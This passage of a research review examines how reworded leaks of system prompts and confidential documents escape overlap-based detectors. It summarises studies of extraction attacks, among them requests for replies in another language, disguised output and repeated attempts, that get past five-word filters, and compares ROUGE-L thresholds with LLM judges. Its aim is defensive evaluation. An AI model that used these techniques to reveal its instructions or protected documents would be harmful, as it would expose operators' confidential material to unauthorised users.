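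Human paraphrases were harder to detect than light scrambling. On the 2012 collection, Kong's detector found 66% of the hand-paraphrased text, compared with 78% of the lightly scrambled text. No other detector in the 2012 and 2013 contests found more of the hand-paraphrased text, and the baseline found 8%. Heavy scrambling was harder still, with a best recall of 28%, but it produces gibberish that a chatbot user would have little use for.

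No detector found much more than half of the summarized text. Suchomel's detector found the most, 56%, but about a third of what it marked in the summary group was wrong. Glinos's detector, which looked for clusters of frequent topic words, found 49% with hardly any false matches. Summaries made up a small part of the copied text, so a detector could miss most of them and still score well overall. One 2014 entry, by Shrestha and colleagues, had a recall of 0.84 overall but only 0.09 on summaries.

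### Turnitin and PlagScan on machine-paraphrased text

The PAN detectors were research software. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, tested two commercial systems: Turnitin, which has the largest market share, and PlagScan, which had done well in an earlier comparison. They assembled 40 documents from paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, research preprints and student theses, and submitted each one unaltered and in three paraphrased versions, 160 in all.

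Two commercial paraphrasing tools of the time, SpinBot and SpinnerChief, produced the paraphrases, mostly by replacing words with synonyms. SpinnerChief tries to change every fourth word at its default setting and every second word at the higher setting that Wahle and colleagues used. It often finds no replacement, so on average it changed 12.6% of the words at the default setting and 19.4% at the higher one. The table gives the average percentage of each document that the two systems reported as matching other text.

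| Version | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, preprints | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7% | 84.0% | 65.0% | 44.6% |
| SpinnerChief, default | 74.5% | 58.5% | 19.1% | 9.2% |
| SpinnerChief, higher setting | 50.1% | 38.8% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Changing one word in eight was enough to reduce PlagScan's figure for Wikipedia text from 65% to 19%. A system that relies on identical runs of words would lose many matches this way, because a single replacement breaks a run. If each word has a one in eight chance of being replaced, a run of five words survives intact with probability (7/8)⁵, or 51%, and a run of eight with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34%. With one word in five replaced, the figures are 33% and 17%. Neither company publishes its method in enough detail to check this explanation, but the results follow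 a similar pattern.

These percentages measure how much of the text matched, not recall. A teacher who sees that 30% of an essay matches Wikipedia will probably look closer, so Turnitin could still have caught many of the SpinBot documents. Wahle and colleagues note that the systems usually identified the correct source but sometimes counted chance matches. The theses are no use for judging paraphrase detection, since Turnitin reported only 5.4% for the unaltered copies, apparently because most of those theses weren't in its index.

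Wahle and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognize machine-paraphrased text without access to the source. Their best model was almost perfect on text from SpinBot, the tool that had produced its training examples. Its F1 score fell to between 63% and 76% on text from SpinnerChief's default setting, which was not in its training data. This approach doesn't help detect leaks from chatbots, because all of a chatbot's replies are machine-written, whether or not they leak anything.

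### Translation, and translation back again

Between November 2020 and March 2021, Abdelhamid and colleagues tested their eight systems on copied text in English, French and Arabic. Some of it was verbatim, some had gone through an online paraphrasing tool, and they had translated some from one of the three languages into another. All eight systems recognized verbatim Wikipedia text well. Only Copyleaks did at all well on paraphrased text, and only when it came from English or French Wikipedia.

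None of the systems traced a translated text to a source in the original language. Copyleaks and Google's Originality Reports each scored 9 out of 10 on French text translated from English Wikipedia, but Abdelhamid and colleagues checked the reported sources and found a website that republishes English Wikipedia pages in machine-translated French, so the systems had matched French with French. A developer who tests a leak detector on translations should check for similar same-language matches, which could occur if the system prompt already contains some of its instructions in two languages.

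Some research software did somewhat better across languages. Kraus describes a method that uses a multilingual dictionary to turn each document into a network of linked concepts, then compares the networks. It reached a plagdet score of 0.59 on English and Spanish documents from the 2011 PAN collection, higher than that year's contestants. Another method, which relied on features such as character n-grams and translated the document before comparing it, had a recall of only 0.25.

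Tests of back-translation, in which text is translated through one or more other languages and back into the original, have produced very different results. Abdelhamid and colleagues cite a 2016 test by Vani and Gupta in which three plagiarism checkers reported 0% similarity for English text that had been translated into Hindi and back. The best PAN detectors found more than 85% of text that had been through a longer chain of translations. The most likely explanation is that PAN gave its detectors the source document, whereas a commercial checker first has to find the source among billions of pages and usually searches for exact phrases. Differences in the translation software and matching rules may also have contributed.

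### What carries over to model leaks

Much of commercial software's failure on reworded text may come from never finding the source. A chatbot operator already has the source, so the PAN alignment results are a better guide than the Turnitin results. They suggest that an operator who now filters for long exact matches could catch many more reworded leaks just by comparing sentences as weighted lists of words.

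Those detectors would probably be less precise on chatbot replies, because a chatbot's harmless replies share much of their vocabulary with its system prompt, as the refusal in the refund example did. Gienapp and colleagues avoided comparing meaning for a related reason. They expected a detector that matched ideas to flag a great many passages that nobody had copied, because scientific papers in one field discuss the same ideas.

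Length is another difference. PAN's copied passages had at least 50 words, apart from the summaries, which had about 100. Several of the best detectors also discard short matches to avoid false alarms. Sanchez-Perez and colleagues set the minimum at 150 characters and Glinos at 40 words, so both detectors would discard even an exact copy of the twelve-word refund instruction. Wahle and colleagues found that both commercial systems recognized longer passages more reliably. An operator can lower these limits, but PAN's figures don't show how a detector would then perform.

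The rewriting itself has changed most. The paraphrasing tool SpinBot turned "quantum field theory based on operator algebras" into a "quantum field hypothesis dependent on administrator algebras", a mistake that today's language models would be unlikely to make. In *Paraphrase Detection*, Becker, Ruas and colleagues (2023) compared seven detection methods on twelve collections of paraphrases. They concluded that human paraphrases were generally harder to detect because machine paraphrases stayed closer to the original. Two of the collections came partly from the same source, one paraphrased by people and the other by T5, an early language model. On these two collections, an n-gram method had an F1 of 0.76 for the machine paraphrases and 0.44 for the human ones.

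Current models rewrite much more like a person than like SpinBot, so n-grams probably now perform closer to the lower figure. In 2025, PAN revisited the subject using passages that large language models had rewritten. Methods that compare meaning found much of the copied text but also raised many false alarms.

Gienapp and colleagues argued for ignoring heavy paraphrase because people copy to save effort, and thorough rewording takes effort. That was reasonable for scientific papers written before 2018, but it fails for chatbots because a model can reword a whole system prompt as easily as it can copy it.

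Speed should not be a major problem for a live leak detector. In the 2014 contest, the Sanchez-Perez detector processed 5,185 pairs of documents in under 26 minutes, or about 0.3 seconds per pair. The fastest competitive entry took less than a hundredth of a second, though the slowest took 49 seconds, which is too long for a chatbot user to wait. Mistakes are a harder problem. Abdelhamid and colleagues stress that plagiarism software only points out similar passages, and that a human reviewer decides what they mean. False alarms are tolerable in such software because the reviewer will dismiss them. A live leak detector has to block or allow each reply without a reviewer.

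## How often do overlap detectors miss reworded system prompts?

How often overlap detectors miss a leaked system prompt depends mostly on what attackers ask for. In a 2025 experiment, 3% of extraction attempts succeeded against a filter that blocks any reply sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. When the same requests also asked for a reply in another language, 48% succeeded, with the same model and prompts. The miss rate therefore rises with the share of leaks that are reworded, and the published figure also depends on what the researchers counted as a leak.

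### The five-word filter on weak and strong models

Zhang and colleagues ran the first careful test of this filter in 2023. The filter stopped their basic attack completely, so they asked models to disguise the output with one of two reversible format changes. They then undid the change and applied their usual test, a ROUGE-L recall of at least 0.9. The table gives averages over three sets of prompts. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

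| Model | Basic attack, no filter | Disguised output, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

The filter protected the smallest model because that model could not follow instructions to disguise its output. Most successful attacks on the two larger models used the simpler disguise, since none of the three could reliably apply the harder one. Zhang and colleagues predicted that output filters would protect less as models improved. All three models are weak by current standards, and today's models could easily apply either disguise.

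These disguises keep every word of the prompt, so they test how well the filter handles odd formatting more than how well it catches rewording. Translation is a better test of rewording, and Zhang and colleagues tried it on commercial chatbots. Microsoft's Bing Chat revealed its instructions in Japanese but not when given the same request in English, probably because a filter was checking for the English text.

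They usually could not confirm that a text they obtained was the real prompt, because the companies kept their prompts secret. Claude 3 was an exception, since Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted a version of its system prompt. The text they obtained in French and translated back into English closely matched her version, except for three missing sentences and one extra. Attempts in other languages produced the same differences, so Anthropic had probably edited the prompt after she posted it.

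### What a strict threshold misses

Dong and colleagues measured the misses using the 500 replies that two of them had labelled by hand. The replies came from four models, including GPT-4o, in response to 44 attack queries. Some queries asked for the system prompt verbatim, and others for a translated or rephrased version. To choose the 500, they ranked all their replies by ROUGE-L score and took them at even intervals, so the sample has about the same mix of high and low scores as the full collection.

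The table gives the results for several ROUGE-L thresholds, an LLM judge and a combination of the two. The counts are calculated from the published rates, which imply that 150 of the 500 replies were leaks.

| Method | Leaks found, of 150 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, 0.9 | 55 | 0 | 0.367 | 1.000 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.7 | 95 | 0 | 0.633 | 1.000 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.5 | 114 | 0 | 0.760 | 1.000 |
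| ROUGE-L, 0.46 | 119 | 0 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.40 | 120 | 5 | 0.800 | 0.960 |
| LLM judge | 140 | 17 | 0.933 | 0.892 |
| Combination | 143 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |

At the usual threshold of 0.9, ROUGE-L missed 95 of the 150 leaks. Lowering the threshold to 0.46 more than doubled the number of leaks detected and caused no false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.40 caught only one more leak and caused five false alarms. About 30 of the leaks shared so little wording with the prompt that no sensible threshold would have caught them.

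Some of the 95 leaks missed at the 0.9 threshold were not reworded. Dong and colleagues note that copies mixed with unrelated text received widely varying scores. Extra text in the reply cannot lower ROUGE-L recall, so they probably used the ROUGE-L F-score, which combines recall with the share of the reply that matches. If a model copies a 100-word prompt exactly into a 200-word reply, the recall is 1.0 and the matching share is 0.5, which gives an F-score of 0.67, below the threshold. The 0.367 miss rate therefore overstates how often rewording alone causes a miss, and the 30 low-scoring leaks are a better guide to heavy rewording.

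An operator whose chatbot answers ordinary customers from short instructions should also expect more false alarms than the perfect precision at 0.46 suggests. In the refund example, a harmless refusal scored higher than a paraphrase that gave the limit away. Nothing like that happened in this experiment, but its system prompts were mostly paragraphs describing a role, such as a babysitter or a language detector, and a harmless reply would seldom repeat half of such a paragraph in order. All the replies were also responses to attacks.

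The judge was Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from 2024. It found 21 more leaks than the best ROUGE-L threshold but raised 17 false alarms. The combined detector flags every reply with a ROUGE-L score above 0.46. For the rest, it uses the judge but accepts a verdict of "leak" only if the judge's explanation names a specific kind of leak, such as a translation or an encoding. That rule removed all but one of the false alarms.

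Dong and colleagues appear to have chosen the 0.46 threshold on the same 500 replies, so both the threshold and the combination would probably do slightly worse on new ones. With only 150 leaks, the 0.367 could also easily be off by eight percentage points in either direction by chance. Neither problem is large enough to explain the difference between finding 55 leaks and finding 143.

### Asking for the prompt in another language

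Jawad and Brunel (2025) report the 3% and 48% in *PSM*, where they tested the five-word filter as a comparison for their own defence. They used 59 attack queries from Raccoon, a public benchmark, and then added to each a request for a reply in another language. They took 30 prompts from each of two sets. The "synthetic" set imitates the system prompts of real applications, such as customer support, and UNNATURAL consists of task instructions written by a language model.

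An LLM judge checked whether each reply contained a paraphrase that fully preserved the prompt's meaning. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded by this standard.

| Prompt set and model | Original queries, no filter | Original queries, filter | Other language, no filter | Other language, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |
| Synthetic, GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
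| Synthetic, GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| UNNATURAL, GPT-5-mini | 22% | 9% | 25% | 22% |
| UNNATURAL, GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 1% | 37% | 29% |
| UNNATURAL, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 1% | 15% | 10% |

For GPT-4.1-mini with the synthetic prompts, the filter blocked about 95% of the extractions that would otherwise have succeeded with the original queries, but less than a fifth when the attacker asked for a reply in another language. On UNNATURAL, it reduced the success rate of other-language requests only from 37% to 29%. The filter may have caught the few replies it did because they still quoted some English.

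GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three models, got past the filter fairly often even under the original queries. It seldom copied its prompt. With no filter and the synthetic prompts, 42% of the original queries succeeded according to the judge, but only 2% reached a ROUGE-L recall of 0.9. For a separate set of 22 politely worded requests, the rates were 54% according to the judge and 0% by ROUGE-L. The model apparently paraphrased its instructions without being asked to, so someone who measured leaks only by overlap would have concluded that it kept its prompt secret.

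The choice of measure also changes how well a defence appears to work. Jawad and Brunel added a sentence to the synthetic prompts telling the model not to reveal or describe its instructions. For GPT-4.1-mini under the polite requests, this cut the success rate by almost nine tenths as measured by ROUGE-L (from 26% to 3%), but by two fifths according to the judge (from 78% to 47%). Much of the apparent protection under ROUGE-L came from replies that still disclosed the prompt in other words.

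The judge also made mistakes. Another defence put a decoy instruction about a superhero in front of the real prompt. With this defence, 60% of the original queries to GPT-4.1-mini with the synthetic prompts succeeded by ROUGE-L, but only 41% did according to the judge. So in at least 19% of attempts, the judge answered no even though the reply contained nine tenths of the prompt's words in order. The decoy may have caused these errors. Jawad and Brunel report no comparison of their judge with human labels, so its percentages are best read as estimates, but an error of this size would not explain a jump from 3% to 48%.

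### One attempt or two hundred

These percentages are averages over many queries, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Of the replies that Dong and colleagues collected from Qwen-2.5-7B, 28.8% leaked the model's prompt. When they repeated each query, the model leaked its prompt at least once for 47.2% of prompt-query pairs.

In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) tested the five-word filter against a persistent attacker. They gave 88 system prompts to each of three models, sent 193 attack queries to each prompt-model pair, and used another model to pick the most promising reply. They counted a prompt as leaked if that reply contained a sentence with the same meaning as any sentence in the prompt. They checked this with embedding similarity and a model that judges whether two sentences imply each other.

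The filter protected only 42.8% of the 264 combinations of prompt and model. The published rates work out to 24 of the 88 prompts leaking from the smallest, 3.8-billion-parameter model, 52 from Llama-3.1-8B, and 75 from Llama-3.1-70B. Zhang and colleagues had found the same increase with model size in older models. Zhuang and colleagues also attribute the increase to larger models more reliably following instructions to obscure their output.

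These figures look much worse than the 3% for GPT-4.1-mini partly because the standard is looser. One matching sentence is enough, and that sentence may reveal only that the chatbot classifies film reviews, which few owners would mind disclosing. But a persistent attacker is realistic, and a 3% success rate per attempt understates the risk from a user who can keep trying.

The experiment also measured how the filter affected ordinary answers. One group of prompts contained worked examples of arithmetic problems. With the filter on, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on such problems fell to 5% of its normal level, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell to 38%. Correct answers probably reused phrases from the examples, so the filter deleted them. All eight prompts in this group still leaked from the 70B model. On the other tasks, the models kept at least 81% of their normal performance.

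### When the filter and the success test measure the same thing

A filter can seem to stop every leak if researchers measure leaks the same way the filter detects them. Suppose researchers test the five-word filter and count an extraction only when ROUGE-L recall reaches 0.9. A reply can get past the filter by replacing or dropping at least one word in every run of five, but it then keeps at most about four fifths of the prompt's words. Its recall is therefore at most about 0.8, so the researchers don't count it as a leak.

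Such a reply passes the filter and reaches the attacker, but it counts as a failed attack no matter how faithful it is. The published success rate is 0%. A reply could score higher only by inserting extra words among the original ones, and ordinary paraphrases do not insert enough of them to reach 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues used this pair of tests when they found that the filter reduced their basic attack's success rate to 0%. They said this was because the attack relied on models reciting the prompt, which is probably right, since models at the time mostly did. But the result would have been 0% even if the models had paraphrased. Their finding that 72.3% of prompts leaked from Llama-2-chat-70B does not have this problem, because a strict success test can miss leaks but is unlikely to report false ones.

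Jawad and Brunel ran a similar risk with their own defence, a short protective text added to the end of the system prompt. They used a language model to improve this text over many rounds and scored each version by how far it lowered ROUGE-L recall, which could have produced a chatbot that merely paraphrased its secrets. To guard against this, they tested the result with the judge and with attacks they had not used in the process. For GPT-4.1-mini with the synthetic prompts, the judge counted 5% of attempts as successful with the original queries and 6% when the queries asked for another language.

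In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tested a filter that blocks any reply containing the whole system prompt or a sufficiently long piece of it. They ran three kinds of attack on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, using three collections of prompts. The attack success rate was 0% in 14 of the 18 combinations and 2% at its highest. Without a defence, some of the same attacks succeeded 99% of the time.

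Das and colleagues counted an extraction when the cosine similarity between the reply and the prompt was at least 0.9. They chose this as a measure of meaning, so a close paraphrase could in principle have counted, and the measurement was not circular. But all the attacks were designed to obtain only the exact text. The filter was therefore tested only on the kind of leak it was built to catch, and the zeros don't show how often it misses reworded leaks.

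Even as a test on copies, the results are less impressive than they look. Instructing GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 not to reveal the prompt was enough to reduce all 18 rates to 0%. The filter also did not always work on smaller models. On Llama-3, one attack still succeeded in 32% of attempts on a collection of very short prompts. Those prompts may have been too short to contain a piece of the required length, in which case changing a single character would have been enough to get a copy through.

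### A study in which ROUGE-L beat the judge

Overlap detection did better in one comparison. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, attacked ten models that answered questions using two short documents. The first message combined an ordinary question with a request for the hidden text. The second complained that the model had failed to comply and repeated the request, which raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%.

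To choose how to count leaks, they labelled 200 replies by hand, 100 for each message, and compared ROUGE-L recall with a GPT-4 judge. They applied the 0.9 threshold separately to the instructions and the documents, so leaking either one counted as a leak. The last column of the table is calculated from their published figures.

| Method | Message | Recall | Precision | Harmless replies correctly passed |
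|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | First | 1.00 | 0.64 | 84% |
| GPT-4 judge | First | 0.81 | 0.64 | 83% |
| ROUGE-L recall | Second | 1.00 | 0.96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 judge | Second | 1.00 | 0.87 | 42% |

The sample was small. The rates imply that only about 20 of the first 100 replies were leaks, so the difference between a recall of 1.00 and 0.81 is about four replies. The percentages of harmless replies for the second message are based on roughly 15 cases. The gap could have been much smaller with a different 200 replies, although chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

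The judge also performed poorly, wrongly flagging more than half of the harmless replies after the second message. A correct answer in this set-up repeats information from the documents, and GPT-4 may have misclassified this as a leak. Dong and colleagues' Qwen judge had an easier task because it only had to consider system prompts. A judge's performance evidently depends on the model, its instructions and the kind of text it has to protect, so neither result measures the accuracy of LLM judges in general.

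The main explanation for the two studies' different results is that overlap works when leaks are mostly copies. In the sample labelled by Agarwal and colleagues, ROUGE-L caught every leak at a threshold of 0.9, so each leak contained at least nine tenths of the instructions or the documents, in order, and none was heavily reworded. Agarwal and colleagues say that models sometimes did paraphrase, but either those replies were too rare to appear in the sample or the labellers did not count them as leaks. In the sample labelled by Dong and colleagues, only 55 of 150 leaks reached 0.9.

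The low precision after the first message should make the method of Agarwal and colleagues overestimate leakage, though they suggest it causes an underestimate. A method that finds every leak but also flags harmless replies counts too many leaks. At a precision of 0.64, about a third of the leaks it counts are not real.

### Planted secrets in current models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and none of the experiments ran an overlap filter on a leading model from 2026. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) provide much newer evidence about the leaks themselves. They tested the 363 text models available in October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, not even through translation.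 An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code.

The attack extracted the secret code from 296 of the 363 models (82%). It failed on 50, and the other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. Four models released later also revealed the code, bringing the total to 300. Models that revealed it include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also powered the attacking agent.

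The 50 models that didn't reveal their codes include many of the newest from the largest companies, such as Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. After getting codes from the easier models, the researcher and the agent spent about 2,700 more conversations on the difficult ones and obtained only one more. That is good evidence of progress, but Serpa and colleagues rightly say that it doesn't prove those models would resist other methods. Progress was also uneven, since GPT-5 didn't reveal its code but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

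In about four fifths of the 300 successes, the model first revealed the code in a translated or rewritten version of its instructions. The attack involved a language other than English, most often French, in 170 cases and asked for an English paraphrase in another 67. These figures do not show which method works best, because the agent tried French first and used later methods only on the models that French had failed to break.

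A five-word filter would probably have missed most of the translated replies. Serpa and colleagues tested no output filters, but they counted a success only when the complete code appeared unchanged in a reply, so an exact search for the code would have stopped all 300. This supports searching for passwords and access keys directly.

The same definition excludes partial, encoded and paraphrased disclosures of the code, so the study may understate how many models would leak in some form. The study also provides little evidence about secrets that a model can reword, such as the shop's refund limit, because the attacks often included an instruction to leave the code unchanged.

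## When does an answer drawn from confidential documents leak them?

An operator usually wants to hide a system prompt from every user, but retrieved documents are confidential only from some users. For example, a personnel manager might be allowed to read a redundancy plan that other staff can't see, even though they all use the same office assistant. An answer that restates a document is therefore a leak only if the person reading it isn't allowed to see that document, and comparing the answer with the document can't show whether they are.

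### Why these systems paraphrase by design

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software splits the documents into short passages in advance and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. It also turns each question into a vector, and the model answers from the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

A good answer restates the retrieved passages, usually in other words, and the documents can supply most of its value. In one test in *KFS-RAG* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model answered questions that required combining facts from several articles. Its ROUGE-L score against the reference answers was 0.07 without retrieval and 0.59 with it. An operator who blocked every answer that restated its sources would lose nearly all of that gain.

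### One sentence, several readers

Suppose a chain of shops has a memo that only regional managers may read: "We will close the Leeds shop on 31 March and offer its eleven staff jobs in York." The office assistant writes this sentence on four occasions: "The Leeds shop is due to close at the end of March."

| Who reads the sentence | Is it a leak? |
|---|---|
| A regional manager planning the spring rota | No, because she may read the memo |
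| A sales assistant in Leeds who asked about booking a holiday in April | Yes |
| Customers, because the manager asked for a draft newsletter and sent it without checking | Yes, although the person who asked was authorized |
| The sales assistant, a day after the company announces the closure | No, because the fact is now public |

A detector that compares the sentence with the memo gives all four rows the same score, so no threshold can separate them. This would be true even if the detector recognized every paraphrase.

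### Checking permissions

The most direct protection is to search only the files that the user may open, so that the memo never enters the model's context when the sales assistant asks. Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). But many employees can open far more files than anyone intended, because of company-wide sharing and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. If someone saved the memo in a folder open to all staff, the sales assistant was technically authorized to read it, though she would never have found it without Copilot.

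Additional rules can fail too. Early in 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat summarize emails labelled confidential, even though companies had set up data-loss prevention rules to stop this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer reports to 21 January and says the error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. John adds that these were the users' own folders. Copilot Chat broke the rule, but it was mostly showing people emails they had written themselves.

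In 2025, models were unreliable at deciding who may know what. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), one classifier was right 89.7% of the time but granted 18.3% of the requests it should have refused. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models on database questions and found a trade-off between preventing leaks and answering legitimate requests. Summaries of a model's reasoning also need to be checked for leaks. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave away protected content or its password in an answer, but it often revealed the password in the summary of its reasoning.

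### A filter that stopped the copies

If a confidential document enters the model's context when the user shouldn't see it, a filter on the output is the last chance to catch the leak. A 2024 experiment tested such a filter on a small model that answered medical questions from retrieved documents. The filter blocked an answer if its named entities (such as people, organizations and treatments) overlapped with those in the source by more than 95%. The table gives the share of extraction attempts that succeeded.

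| Defence | Verbatim extraction | Paraphrased extraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Instruction not to repeat the documents | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The 0.0% was guaranteed, because the researchers counted verbatim extractions with the same 95% test that the filter used. The 43.0% is more informative, since it means the filter stopped only about a third of the paraphrased extractions that would otherwise have succeeded. The model is old and weak by current standards, but the filter's weakness doesn't depend on the model.

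### When one agent summarizes for another

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that pass summaries to each other. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied what those summaries leave out. They wrote 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration. Each includes a transcript with facts that the next agent needs, a sensitive detail that it doesn't need, and a rule about that detail, such as not to mention an appointment with an immigration lawyer. Combining the scenarios with five summary formats and four ways of passing the summary on gave 720 possible tests, of which they ran 180 per model.

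Short summaries preserved the needed facts much better than the rules. On a scale where 1 means everything survived, GPT-5-mini's 25-word summaries scored 0.997 for the facts and 0.690 for the rules, while DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 0.972 and 0.580.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had the next agent write something for an outside audience. They used 12 scenarios and four versions of the task, which gave 48 outputs per model. When the agent received the sensitive detail without any rule, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in all 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 37. With an explicit rule, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 2 outputs and DeepSeek in 1. A vague request to "use discretion" made little difference, with disclosures in 44 and 38 outputs.

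Two detectors were used together to count these disclosures. A matcher searched for forbidden phrases and hand-picked aliases for each scenario, and an LLM judge labelled each output as exact, paraphrase, category inference or none. "Category inference" means that the output reveals what kind of secret there is, such as a health problem, without stating the secret itself.

The matcher agreed perfectly with human labels on 144 GPT-5-mini outputs, but Wang and colleagues had built its lists from those same outputs. On the outputs with the vague rule, it did worse:

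| Outputs checked | Matcher | Judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, GPT-5-mini | 37 of 48 | Found 98% of leaks | 44 of 48 |
| Vague rule, DeepSeek | 26 of 48 | Found 95% of leaks | 38 of 48 |
| Phrases removed, GPT-5-mini | 0 of 288 | 31 of 288 | 5 of 40 high-risk outputs |
| Phrases removed, DeepSeek | 0 of 288 | 39 of 288 | 14 of 48 high-risk outputs |

The matcher therefore missed at least 7 of GPT-5-mini's 44 leaks and 12 of DeepSeek's 38. The judge's percentages for the vague rule also include a few outputs written under an explicit rule.

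For the last two rows, software deleted the forbidden phrases and aliases from the summaries before the next agent saw them. The matcher then searched the final outputs for the same phrases, so its zeros mostly confirm that the deletion worked. Some outputs still revealed the secret's category. One no longer contained the words "lost their job" but included a warning not to share the person's "employment status or related details".

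On these outputs the judge erred the other way, flagging too much general language about sensitive subjects. Two people from outside the team checked 130 of the outputs. Both saw a leak in 10 of them, and they disagreed about another 27. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.39, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Between 8% and 28% of these outputs leaked, depending on how many of the disputed cases count as leaks. The judge's rates of 11% and 14% fall inside that range, but the range is too wide to show how accurate the judge was.

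In a related test with 15 combinations of model and rule, the judge counted one leak fewer than the matcher in each of two combinations. Either the judge missed a listed phrase or the matcher recorded a false positive.

The most effective protection in the study attached a list of permitted audiences to every fact. With these labels, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek leaked in any of 48 outputs. When Wang and colleagues made 30% of the labels wrong, leaks rose to 11 and 15, respectively. They took the correct labels from scenarios they had invented, but a company would have to label real documents, which is much harder. An unnamed stronger model that saw the full transcript leaked only once in 48 outputs.

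### Checking for protected facts

If a leak depends on which facts reach which readers, a detector can check for that directly. The owner lists the facts to protect and who may know each one. A model then checks whether each reply entails any listed fact, meaning that anyone who believed the reply would also have to believe the fact. The detector raises an alarm if the reply entails a listed fact that the reader isn't allowed to know.

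For the Leeds memo, the list might contain "The Leeds shop will close", "The Leeds shop will close in March" and "The Leeds staff will get offers of jobs in York". The first entry is needed because a reply that the shop will close "this spring" entails the closure but not the month. The check also has to be applied to the question and reply together. If the sales assistant asks whether the shop is closing and the AI assistant answers "Yes", the reply discloses the closure, but "Yes" entails nothing by itself.

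This approach works where word overlap is misleading. A paraphrase entails the same facts as the original, and so does a translation if the model can process the language. A refusal that repeats half of the memo's vocabulary entails none of those facts.

Researchers already use this kind of check to measure leaks. *Leak@k* (2025) tests whether models have forgotten training data that developers tried to remove. It gives a small classifier the model's response and the correct answer, and counts a leak if the response entails the answer. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn company documents into lists of private questions and answers, such as a question about one retailer's traffic growth in 2020 and its answer, 15%. A judge then compared an observer's inferences with these answers and marked each inference as a full match, a partial match, ambiguous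 or incorrect. Using such a list avoids counting general knowledge as a leak.

Their experiments also show a limit of checking outputs one at a time. An observer saw only the web searches that an AI research agent made while it worked with private files. In one example, two searches are about a retailer's traffic growth, and a third is for something else that involves the figure 15%. None of the three discloses the growth rate, but someone who sees all of them can work it out. To catch this, a detector would have to keep a record of everything a reader has received so far and check it all together, which takes more computing.

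Hints are even harder to detect. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories that left out a secret word, but the themes and descriptions often revealed it. Small models showed no such leakage, and short jokes revealed almost nothing. An office assistant could leak the Leeds closure in the same way by advising against booking any holiday in April, even though that advice doesn't entail any fact on the list.

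The main practical obstacle is making the list. A model would have to write it for a large document collection, and the model will miss some facts and include others that nobody needs to protect. The list would also gather the company's secrets in one place, so it would need protection too. None of these studies measured a fact list's recall and false alarms on live replies to users with different permissions, so the case for using one as a live detector rests more on reasoning than on tests.

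### Products that look for sensitive data

Some commercial data-loss-prevention systems now analyze context as well as patterns, but that is different from recognizing a reworded memo. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system at a payments company that checks requests before they go to an outside model provider. It combines fixed patterns with a trained model because the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the policy, it blocks the request, masks the sensitive part or replaces that part with a realistic substitute. Its designers say it reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that nothing gets through. The system looks for types of data, such as payment details, and the Leeds sentence contains none.

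Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal information. They split medical notes into single claims and had a model judge how much of each claim survived. By this measure, 74% of the information remained after the tool had removed names, dates and similar details. The same method recovered only 85% from unaltered notes. The tool removed little of what the notes disclosed because it was designed to remove identifiers, and most of a patient's history contains none.

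Microsoft's sensitivity labels depend on where content came from, so applying them doesn't require comparing meanings. Since July 2026, a file that Copilot creates inherits the highest label of any source it used, as Kusenberg (2026) explains in *Copilot Created the Document*. The label applies however thoroughly Copilot rewords the text, but even a harmless file gets the label of its most sensitive source.

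### Giving the model less to leak

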